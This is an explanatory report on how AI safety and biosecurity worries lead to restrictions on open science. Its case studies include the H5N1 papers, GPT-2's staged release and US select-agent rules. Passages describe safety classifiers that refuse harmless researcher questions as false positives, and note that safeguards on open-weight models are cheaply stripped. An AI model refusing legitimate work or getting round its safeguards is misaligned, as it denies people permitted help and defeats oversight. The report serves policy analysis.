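# How AI safety concerns affect open science and evidence synthesis

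## Open science, evidence synthesis and the risks that lead to restrictions

Open science is the practice of making papers, data, code and materials freely available for others to check and reuse. In the past few years, worry about how artificial intelligence might use or affect that material has led journals, research funders, AI companies and governments to withhold some of it and to limit what researchers may ask an AI system to do. Some restrictions are meant to keep dangerous people from obtaining weapons, and others to prevent worthless papers from being produced in large numbers. Both kinds also affect researchers who have nothing to do with weapons or worthless papers.

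The first international standard on open science is the Recommendation on Open Science (2021) of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which 193 countries adopted that November. It covers articles, data, source code, teaching materials and hardware designs, and articles behind a paywall do not count as open under it. One purpose of open science is to let other researchers check results. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025). Researchers had applied a calculation to a large data set, and it was quietly corrected decades later, once faster computers had made it trivial to check. Another purpose is reuse. Feilim Mac Gabhann of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* told the same workshop that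 98 percent of published computational studies share their code, and that other scientists extend and improve it. The third purpose is wider access, regardless of a reader's country, income or career stage.

Even committed advocates of open science treat openness as a means to rigorous research. In *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, Carly Strasser (2026) looks back on her long career in the field and agrees with a colleague that "rigorous is the goal and open is how we get there."

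### What a systematic review needs from other people's work

Evidence synthesis means combining the results of many studies by a stated method to answer one question. Its most demanding form is the systematic review, which searches for all relevant studies, selects them by fixed criteria and appraises their quality. The best-known producer is Cochrane, a non-profit network founded in 1993, whose reviews underpin World Health Organization guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria. *Chapter I* of the Cochrane handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) lists among the influential reviews one of corticosteroids for women at risk of giving birth early and another that raised doubts about a commonly used class of influenza drugs.

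Before collecting any results, systematic reviewers write a protocol that states the question and the rules for including a study. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) write in *Chapter 3* of the same handbook that this advance commitment helps distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one. The reviewers then search databases, registers and sometimes unpublished reports from drug companies. They screen the results by reading titles, abstracts and finally whole papers against their criteria. They extract the numbers from the studies that pass (how many patients, which outcomes, what happened in each group) and appraise each study for flaws that could bias its result. Finally, they synthesize the findings, often through a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of the effects the studies found. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol.

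Missing material affects each step of an evidence synthesis differently. A search cannot find a paper that nobody has posted, and reviewers cannot extract data from a withheld table or appraise a withheld method. Missing studies make the answer less precise, and if they differ from the available ones, they also shift the average. The Cochrane Handbook has a separate chapter on bias from missing results.

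### Misuse and unreliability

AI poses two separate dangers to this system. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which similarly distinguishes malicious use from malfunction. In research, the second category has to be somewhat wider, because a person can produce bad papers with a model that works properly.

Misuse means that someone uses published knowledge or a capable model to help cause harm. The concern applies to dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. Most of the examples come from biology and so involve biosecurity, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines as preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents (accidents fall under biosafety). Dawn Bloxwich,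 whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the same information is used to make a bioweapon and the vaccine.

Sean Ekins, who owns a drug-discovery company, told the National Academies workshop that he had no training in this problem when he encountered it. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues switched their AI model from finding medicines to proposing molecules with properties like those of known toxins. An article about this was put online by mistake and stayed public for a month. People who wanted the technology for malicious purposes later contacted him, and he refused them. The case fits what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Peer review is meant to catch errors, so it offers little protection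 against papers that are dangerous because they are accurate.

How much an AI system adds to the danger depends on its uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a task compared with what they could do without the system. Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, use a novice with only the internet as their baseline. Against that baseline, a model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

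Uplift on one task is also far from enough to carry out an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's work on AI and biotechnology, describes information from a model as one small step on a path that also requires materials, laboratory work and a motive. She acknowledges that the end-to-end risk is very hard to test. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek account of that newspaper's September 2026 analysis; models built specifically for biology could change that. The same account reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, though it is much less clear how far a model would have helped them.

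The risk of unreliability is that AI-generated or AI-assisted work corrupts the scientific record. The standard example is NHANES, a United States health survey whose data anyone can download in a form ready for AI tools. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes large numbers of papers built on one template, each relating a single factor to a single disease without correcting for the false discoveries that so many tests will produce. It counted four articles a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). The link to AI is partly inferred from timing and style, but it is plausible because paper mills, which mass-produce manuscripts for sale, depend on volume and so stand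 to gain most from cheap writing (*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*).

Retracted trials can distort the systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that rely on them. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials to 847 systematic reviews. They recalculated the 3,902 meta-analyses they could reproduce, leaving out the retracted trials. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Meta-analyses of few studies changed the most. Sixty-eight badly distorted reviews had informed 157 guideline documents for clinicians. The trials had been retracted for any reason, so the figures don't measure how much AI contributes, and they describe only meta-analyses that already contained a retracted trial.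 They do show how a fabricated trial could affect a patient's care. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction.

Limiting access to research material is the obvious step against misuse, but it conflicts with the usual remedy for unreliability, which is to disclose more. Raw data, code and a plan registered in advance let others catch fabrication. If an author leaves out a method to frustrate an attacker, reviewers cannot appraise that method. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised the related difficulty that editors and biosafety officers need the restricted knowledge themselves to judge what is dangerous.

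Yet more openness does not always make research more reliable. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, call the problem circular because open data provide both the material for AI-generated fraud and the audit trail for detecting it. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers have responded by refusing studies based solely on NHANES, which also excludes careful work on the data. The *Journal of Global Health* has a milder policy of asking authors to explain five aspects of their analysis. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* doubts that this will keep working, since a model can write the explanations too.

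### Where a restriction can act

Between a laboratory result and the person who uses it there are four points at which someone can step in.

The earliest restriction is often on publication. An ecologist who reports a rare orchid but leaves out the map reference has restricted publication, and hardly anyone objects. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* told the National Academies workshop that publishers expect data and code but allow exceptions for privacy, including for endangered species, and treat biosecurity case by case. AI researchers also restrict access to their own tests. The public can see two examples from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 evaluations of AI models on biological tasks, but access to the full set is restricted. Timing matters because, in Sigurðsson's experience at arXiv, others copy and archive a paper at once, and taking it down afterwards draws attention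 to it.

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the data they use to train a model. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, gave the workshop the standard objection to withholding data, which is that legitimate users get a weaker tool while a determined attacker can retrain the model on data from elsewhere.

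Releasing the model itself also raises safety concerns. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can keep their copy, whereas a company that offers a chatbot through a website holds the model and can change the rules overnight. Guerra's team at RAND found that stripping the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. Independence from the developer is also a reason for scientists to want these models. Strasser points out that a researcher can run one without sending any data to an AI company.

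The last point is the answer to a user's request. For example, a chatbot may refuse to tell a pharmacy student how a certain poison acts on nerves. The refusal may come from a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it classifies as risky. If the question was harmless, the refusal is a false positive. Some of these errors are hard to avoid because defenders and attackers make similar requests. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about computer security, where limits on harmful uses can slow the people who look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them.

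At any of these points, there can be options between sharing fully and not sharing at all. One is managed access, which gives data, code or a model only to users who meet stated conditions, often in tiers that grow stricter with the risk. UK Biobank, a large British store of health data, works this way. Researchers anywhere may apply, and a committee reviews each proposal. Successful applicants sign an agreement, pay a fee and must cite their application number in their publications. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run comparable programmes that vet users who want advanced capabilities.

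Conditions on data access are only as effective as their enforcement. Maupin and colleagues audited 321 papers that used UK Biobank data. They could not find a valid application number for 7% of the papers, and found that 25% had drifted substantially from the research goals disclosed on the Biobank's website. They chose topics already known for formulaic work, so these rates do not apply to Biobank research in general, and some of the drift may reflect changes that the Biobank approved but did not announce.

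### Three positions on the default

Much of the argument is about what should happen when nobody can say how large a risk is.

One camp holds that science should stay open unless someone shows harm. UNESCO roughly agrees, saying that access should be "as open as possible" and that restrictions must be "proportionate and justified" on listed grounds, which include national security. In 1982 a National Academies committee considered whether open physics research was helping the Soviet missile programme, and concluded that open scientific achievement makes a country safer than secrecy does. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who recounted this at the 2025 workshop, also argued that barriers to influenza research are part of why scientists know too little about the H5N1 strain now circulating in birds and cows. Sigurðsson thought restrictions were sometimes necessary but usually futile,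 since they delay the spread of knowledge without preventing it. Mathew and Soete, in *Open Science in an Age of Nationalised Scientific Purpose*, argue that governments which recast science around security and competitiveness erode the openness on which scientific leadership depends.

Others accept openness as the rule but want exceptions for specific hazards. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) write that governments "should be wary of imposing barriers to data access", but argue that open access is the wrong default for a narrow subset of newly created biological data. Their scheme of graded biosecurity data levels leaves the vast majority of biological data untouched, and they would lift the limits for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They also expect that controlling the most dangerous data would make the open release of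 models less worrying. The proposal depends on identifying dangerous data in advance, and they describe their categories as preliminary.

The third position prioritizes restriction where harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if a discovery allowed mass destruction with widely available materials, publishing it openly would endanger everyone. AI systems that rapidly generate new knowledge make such a discovery more likely and its spread impossible to undo, according to the paper. It acknowledges that restriction concentrates power and that broad access may speed up countermeasures, but responds that attackers may have the advantage over defenders in biology. Its proposal is milder than this premise suggests. It recommends a spectrum of structured access, much like managed access, with international consortia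 for the most sensitive topics.

The two camps differ most sharply in how they interpret an inconclusive test. Those who start from openness see a failure to find uplift as a reason to release, while those who start from the risk of catastrophe see a failure to rule it out as a reason to hold back. AI companies have already acted on the second interpretation. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. If Guerra is right that the whole path to an attack is hard to test, inconclusive results will be common, and many decisions will depend on whether the default is to release or hold back.

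### Five questions for any restriction

An editor's deleted paragraph and a company's blocked answer have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What did the restriction cover? A missing method, a missing data set and a refused question impede different people.
2. Against which risk? A rule against misuse needs a plausible attacker whom it would hinder, and a rule against unreliability needs an error that it would catch.
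3. At what cost to research? The cost includes work that nobody started, which leaves no trace in any database.
4. With what effect? An attack that never happened is weak evidence that the restriction stopped it.
5. Who decided? Vinson said of biosecurity cases that journals "don't really have a good general solution", and the United States government has rescinded the oversight policy for dual-use research that it issued in May 2024. Ekins had nobody above him to ask: "I own my own company, so I am the oversight."

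## Two delayed publications: the H5N1 influenza papers and GPT-2

Two disputes over withheld research are old enough for their outcomes to be known. In 2011 a United States advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on H5N1 bird flu, and in 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back most of its text generator, GPT-2. The journals and OpenAI published the withheld material within a year.

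### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is dangerous to people who catch it. Until 2011, scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin then each reported laboratory-modified versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature* in October 2011, according to a press statement from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012). The US government set up this independent committee after the anthrax letters of 2001 to advise it on dual-use research.

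In December the board recommended withholding key details of both studies, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board thought health officials needed to know H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but feared that the full papers would enable others to make the modified virus. It hoped that shortened versions would alert officials without showing how to make the virus.

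Some flu researchers objected at once, including the virologist Peter Palese, who publicly rejected the advice in January 2012. According to the online timeline *H5N1*, researchers in the field announced a moratorium on their own research on 20 January. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year, which was longer than the dispute over the papers lasted.

In February the World Health Organization convened a technical consultation, where participants discussed unpublished data and the two authors clarified their findings. Both then revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and heard from the authors and from security experts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, once he had made some scientific clarifications.

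The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. New evidence about the virus in the wild, some of it not public, also suggested that knowledge of particular mutations could improve international surveillance. The board worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health, and would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic. Kawaoka believed the public-health argument had been important, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The board could also rely on new government rules for overseeing dual-use research, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013) dates to 29 March, the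 day the meeting opened. It expected these rules to catch problems while research was under way, well before a manuscript was ready to publish.

The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's manuscript did give enough information for near-term misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and watching for the published mutations could distract from more important ones. Surveillance at the time was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. No known attack has drawn on the papers, but this hardly settles the disagreement, because the dissenters said only that misuse was possible.

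The obvious compromise was to print shortened papers and give scientists and health officials managed access to the missing details. Both the majority and the minority wanted such an arrangement, but none existed, and the board wrote that creating one raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues". The people who needed the details were spread around the world, some in countries where the virus was endemic, so somebody would have had to decide who qualified, and on what authority, across many legal systems. Gigi Gronvall told the National Academies workshop that sharing research only with people who have legitimate purposes is ideal but extremely difficult in practice. Without a working system for access, redaction would have kept the details from the officials the board wanted to help. Later attempts to manage access to a hazardous paper's data had to solve the same problem.

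NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, seven and eight months after submission. Peer review and revision would have taken up part of that time anyway, so a fairer estimate of the delay is the roughly four months between the December advice and the April approval. In those months the authors supplied data and explanations that changed the majority's assessment. The board was therefore judging revised papers on fuller evidence when it changed its recommendation, and the outcome does not prove that its first request was a mistake. The four months did not produce a way to share sensitive details selectively, which the board urged the government to develop quickly because it expected more such papers.

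### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more in readable prose, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

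*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and larger versions of GPT-2 generally wrote more coherent text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | OpenAI withheld the three larger versions |
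| May | 355 million | OpenAI believed that many others could already train a comparable model |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Other developers had released larger models |

Between releases, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote in its November announcement that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector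 that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, well short of the 99.9% or more it had said in August that a working filter would likely need.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how they might misuse the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no malicious code being shared. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not observe everything, and governments and skilled criminals are the hardest to watch. The largest version was also not public for most of this period, so OpenAI could not learn from its monitoring what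 an immediate full release would have led to.

### Replication

A developer that withholds a model cannot stop others from building the same thing. OpenAI said in February that some researchers had the ability to reproduce its results, and that it hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that a month of rented computing for the full model would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

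After OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. On most of the standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that if they could do this, an overwhelming number of others could too, and that defenders needed such models to counter generated text. They also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI had withheld and gave it away. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the data close to 500,000 times a month.

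Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and intended to publish it. In *Addendum* he reports that it performed significantly worse than GPT-2 despite being identical in most technical details. He decided against publishing after talking with other researchers. His decision is evidence that an appeal to caution can persuade people, but it made little practical difference once the Brown students had published their model. When several groups can build the same model, it stays unreleased only until the least cautious group publishes it.

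The announcement probably shortened that time. Howard observed that the hard step in technology is often showing that something can be done, and OpenAI had shown it publicly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, came to suspect that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had just released it, because some of them wanted to prove the company wrong. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark (2024) also roughly calculated that the cost of training such a model had fallen more than a hundredfold in five years, to around $250. Leaks can end a restriction even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it through a hosted service.

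Withholding details of the flu experiments had a similar limit, since the board expected laboratories around the world to consider similar work. But those laboratories would need virus samples, high-containment facilities and trained staff, while copying GPT-2 required only rented computers and time. Withholding should therefore remain effective for longer in biology, provided that the missing details are what imitators lack.

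OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for just under nine months. The public had a comparable model somewhat earlier, between six and nine months after the announcement, so the effective delay was shorter.

### Who paid for the delay

Many academics thought the restriction affected the wrong people. VentureBeat reported in 2019 that the wider research community could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results, and that François Chollet, who created a widely used AI programming library, called the partial release an irresponsible publicity stunt. Howard was undecided. He thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, and that such a government could easily spend $100,000 on its own model, while a small research group could not. But he also valued the warning time and compared it to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected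 to let others prepare before publishing the details.

How much the delay hurt defenders depends on what they needed. The developers of GROVER, a similar model built to generate and detect fake news, had argued that the best detector of machine-written text is the generator itself, which would be a strong reason to release generators. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this. A different type of model detected GPT-2's text better if it was trained on plenty of GPT-2's output. OpenAI had published large samples of output from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May, so people working on detection could do a good deal without the model itself.

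Checking OpenAI's claims about the full model, however, required the model itself. The partner institutions got access through legal agreements or a secure interface, after what Solaiman and colleagues describe as extensive negotiation. Other researchers had to wait or build their own. The Brown students asked OpenAI's researchers several times about details of the evaluation and got no answer. The objection is right about this kind of checking. The staged release delayed it by only months, but that delay is documented, whereas nobody has shown that holding the model back stopped any misuse.

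### Whether GPT-2 shows that caution is needless

Critics of AI companies still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Gary Marcus did so after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Two months later, the company made a Mythos model widely available with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes both cases as "Scare, hype, release." He also points out that several of the people behind the 2019 GPT-2 announcement now work at Anthropic.

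He has a fair case about GPT-2 itself. Clark concedes that OpenAI ran too few experiments to support its list of feared misuses and had no evidence for its claim about impersonation. Clark writes that all of the listed misuses did eventually occur, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they have so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, producing low-grade text for money, which paper mills also do.

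Withholding a stronger model may still be justified. GPT-2 did little harm largely because it was weak and awkward to use, and those conditions no longer hold. The evidence of danger has also changed. In 2019 OpenAI mostly described what people might do with its model, whereas in 2026 Anthropic reported what Mythos Preview had done. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists these reported results, which include finding a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. In one test on known browser flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. These are Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's later release is only weak evidence of a false alarm, since the company had added safeguards in the meantime.

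This defence can justify any delay. If the harmless release of one model is no evidence about the next, then no record of harmless releases can count in favour of openness, and a developer can always claim that the newest model is the exception. Clark takes this worry seriously. He thinks people who understand a technology may correctly predict how others will misuse it but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely, so such predictions are a bad basis for restrictions now.

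A delay is easier to defend if someone says in advance what evidence would end it. OpenAI promised a public discussion after six months, and in May it listed what it was weighing, such as the ease of replication and signs of misuse, but it never said how much of either would be enough. By November larger models had been public for some time, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give the community a test case of a full staged release. By then the delay was more useful as a publishing experiment than as protection. The biosecurity board had a clearer standard. It would restrict information if someone could directly misuse it to pose a significant and near-term risk, or if no benefit could justify the danger. Its 18 voting members still split over whether one paper met that standard, but they had not written the paper, and they published the dissenters' reasons along with the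 majority's.

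## What earlier restrictions did to research output: pathogen rules, patents and secrecy

Few studies measure how much AI-related caution has hindered science, and there is no good count of the studies that went undone while OpenAI held back GPT-2 or while flu researchers paused their experiments. For some older restrictions, researchers have tried to measure the loss by comparing affected work with similar unaffected work. The best of these studies concern dangerous pathogens, laboratory mice, human genes and wartime inventions.

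### The US rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by pretending that his home was a laboratory. No law prohibited him from having them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that Congress then ordered a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and that from 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving one. Morse co-chaired the government committee that designed this system, so he is well informed but not neutral. When letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked which laboratories held the bacterium. The list it got was probably incomplete, since laboratories that had not sent or received any since 1997 did not have to register.

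Two laws then tightened the system. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups of people from possessing select agents. These included people with serious criminal convictions and most nationals of countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register the agents they held, admit only people who had passed a government background check, and meet security standards that officials could check through inspections. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval.

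Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for these effects in the published literature on anthrax and Ebola. They left out reviews and other papers the rules could not affect, and divided the number of remaining papers by the US research money awarded. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover.

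| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. They did not adjust that range for the control, *Klebsiella*. Papers on *Klebsiella* also became about one and a half times as expensive, which the rules cannot explain. Dividing by that factor leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

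Even these smaller figures do not reflect the rules alone, because the anthrax letters also led to a surge in funding. The biodefense budget of the main US institute for infectious disease research rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. More anthrax and Ebola papers were published after 2002, but a sudden increase in money can lower the number of papers per dollar without any new rule. Some of the money pays for buildings, papers appear years after the grant, and the extra projects may be less productive than those already funded. *Klebsiella* is a poor control for this unless its funding surged too. Morse adds that the kind of research may have changed, that animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

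Interviews indicate, however, that the rules slowed research and diverted some of its funding. Researchers told Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, that paperwork had doubled the time some projects took, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls, as Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010 new staff needed six to nine months just to enter the level below it for training. The Army adds its own requirements, so the two laws account for only part of that wait. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had to spend research funding on security upgrades. The rules clearly added delays and expense, but nobody has established how much.

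The effects on collaboration were milder than many had feared. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that, contrary to predictions, scientists did not leave the field en masse and no small group of institutions came to control access to it. Army laboratories collaborated more than before. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should matter least, so something else may have caused it. Casman's remark to Grant that the laws inhibited international collaboration is broader than this evidence supports.

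Newcomers entered the field, but authors also left it faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. If they moved to unregulated organisms, the anthrax figures overstate the loss to science as a whole.

These rules also have no end date. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on relaxing them, notes that the government has published no criteria for removing an agent from the list. The strictest category has changed only twice, each time to add a pathogen. France also has severe rules, backed by judicial sanctions. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, published in 2024, suggests that after more than ten years, it would be worth evaluating how such rules have affected anthrax research.

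### Easier access to mice and genes

A restriction's effect is easier to identify when the restriction ends for some materials and not for others. In the late 1990s, agreements by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made certain genetically engineered mice, on which the chemical company DuPont had held intellectual property, cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used mice that were each linked to a particular scientific paper. It measured how much research built on the mice covered by the agreements, before and after, and subtracted the change over the same years for mice that were not covered. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in funding.

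Follow-on research increased significantly for the mice that had become easier to use, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of research directions. An early version of the study put the increase at 20 to 40 percent more citations. Murray and colleagues also found that new researchers entered the field, and that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice, although defenders of strong patents would have feared that they would.

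The method assumes that the two groups of mice would otherwise have followed the same trend. Substitution can also distort its estimate, because if a scientist switches from an unaffected mouse to a newly accessible one, the gap between the groups widens even though total research stays the same.

The early estimate for the mice comes from *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010), which is itself a study of human genes. Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the genome. Celera stopped after publishing a draft in 2001, and the public project had sequenced all the same genes by 2003. Between those dates, Celera restricted its data by contract. Academics could view the data and use them without charge for non-commercial research, but could not redistribute them. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.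 Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were covered by these terms for up to two years.

By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications linking it to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project first sequenced in 2001. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. But part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to between 20 and 30 percent.

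Williams made two comparisons that deal with this selection more directly. The first followed the same genes over time and found that publications on a Celera gene increased once it entered the public domain. The second compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the remaining 635, which it released in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which genes were released first. Annual publications on the later group soon caught up, but its genes remained less likely to have a known link to a trait. The results were consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research.

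Of the studies, this one provides the most convincing evidence of cause and effect, but it shares the mouse study's substitution problem, since researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have studied others. Williams does not claim that science would have been better off without Celera, whose competition may have sped up the public project. The restriction was strikingly mild. Everyone knew it would soon end, and academics could publish on the data for free. Some researchers may have worried about patents, because Celera was applying for them on its genes, mostly without success.

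### Wartime secrecy orders

Celera wanted to sell its data, whereas the US Patent Office restricted information for security reasons during the Second World War. From July 1940 the office could suspend patent applications and order applicants to keep their inventions secret. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 they risked prison if they disobeyed. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders, one for roughly every 25 applications. The orders covered subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted some early, but most stayed in force until a general cancellation on 30 November 1945. By the end of that year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

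Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Because a simple comparison would make secrecy appear to increase citations, Gross compared patents that had been secret for different lengths of time. Most orders ended on the same day, so an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Measured against other patents of their own class and year, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later. The pattern did not appear among about 13,000 patents that officials had evaluated for secrecy and left open, which suggests that secrecy caused it. The comparison between years would be invalid if officials had applied different standards later in the war, but Gross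 found little sign of this.

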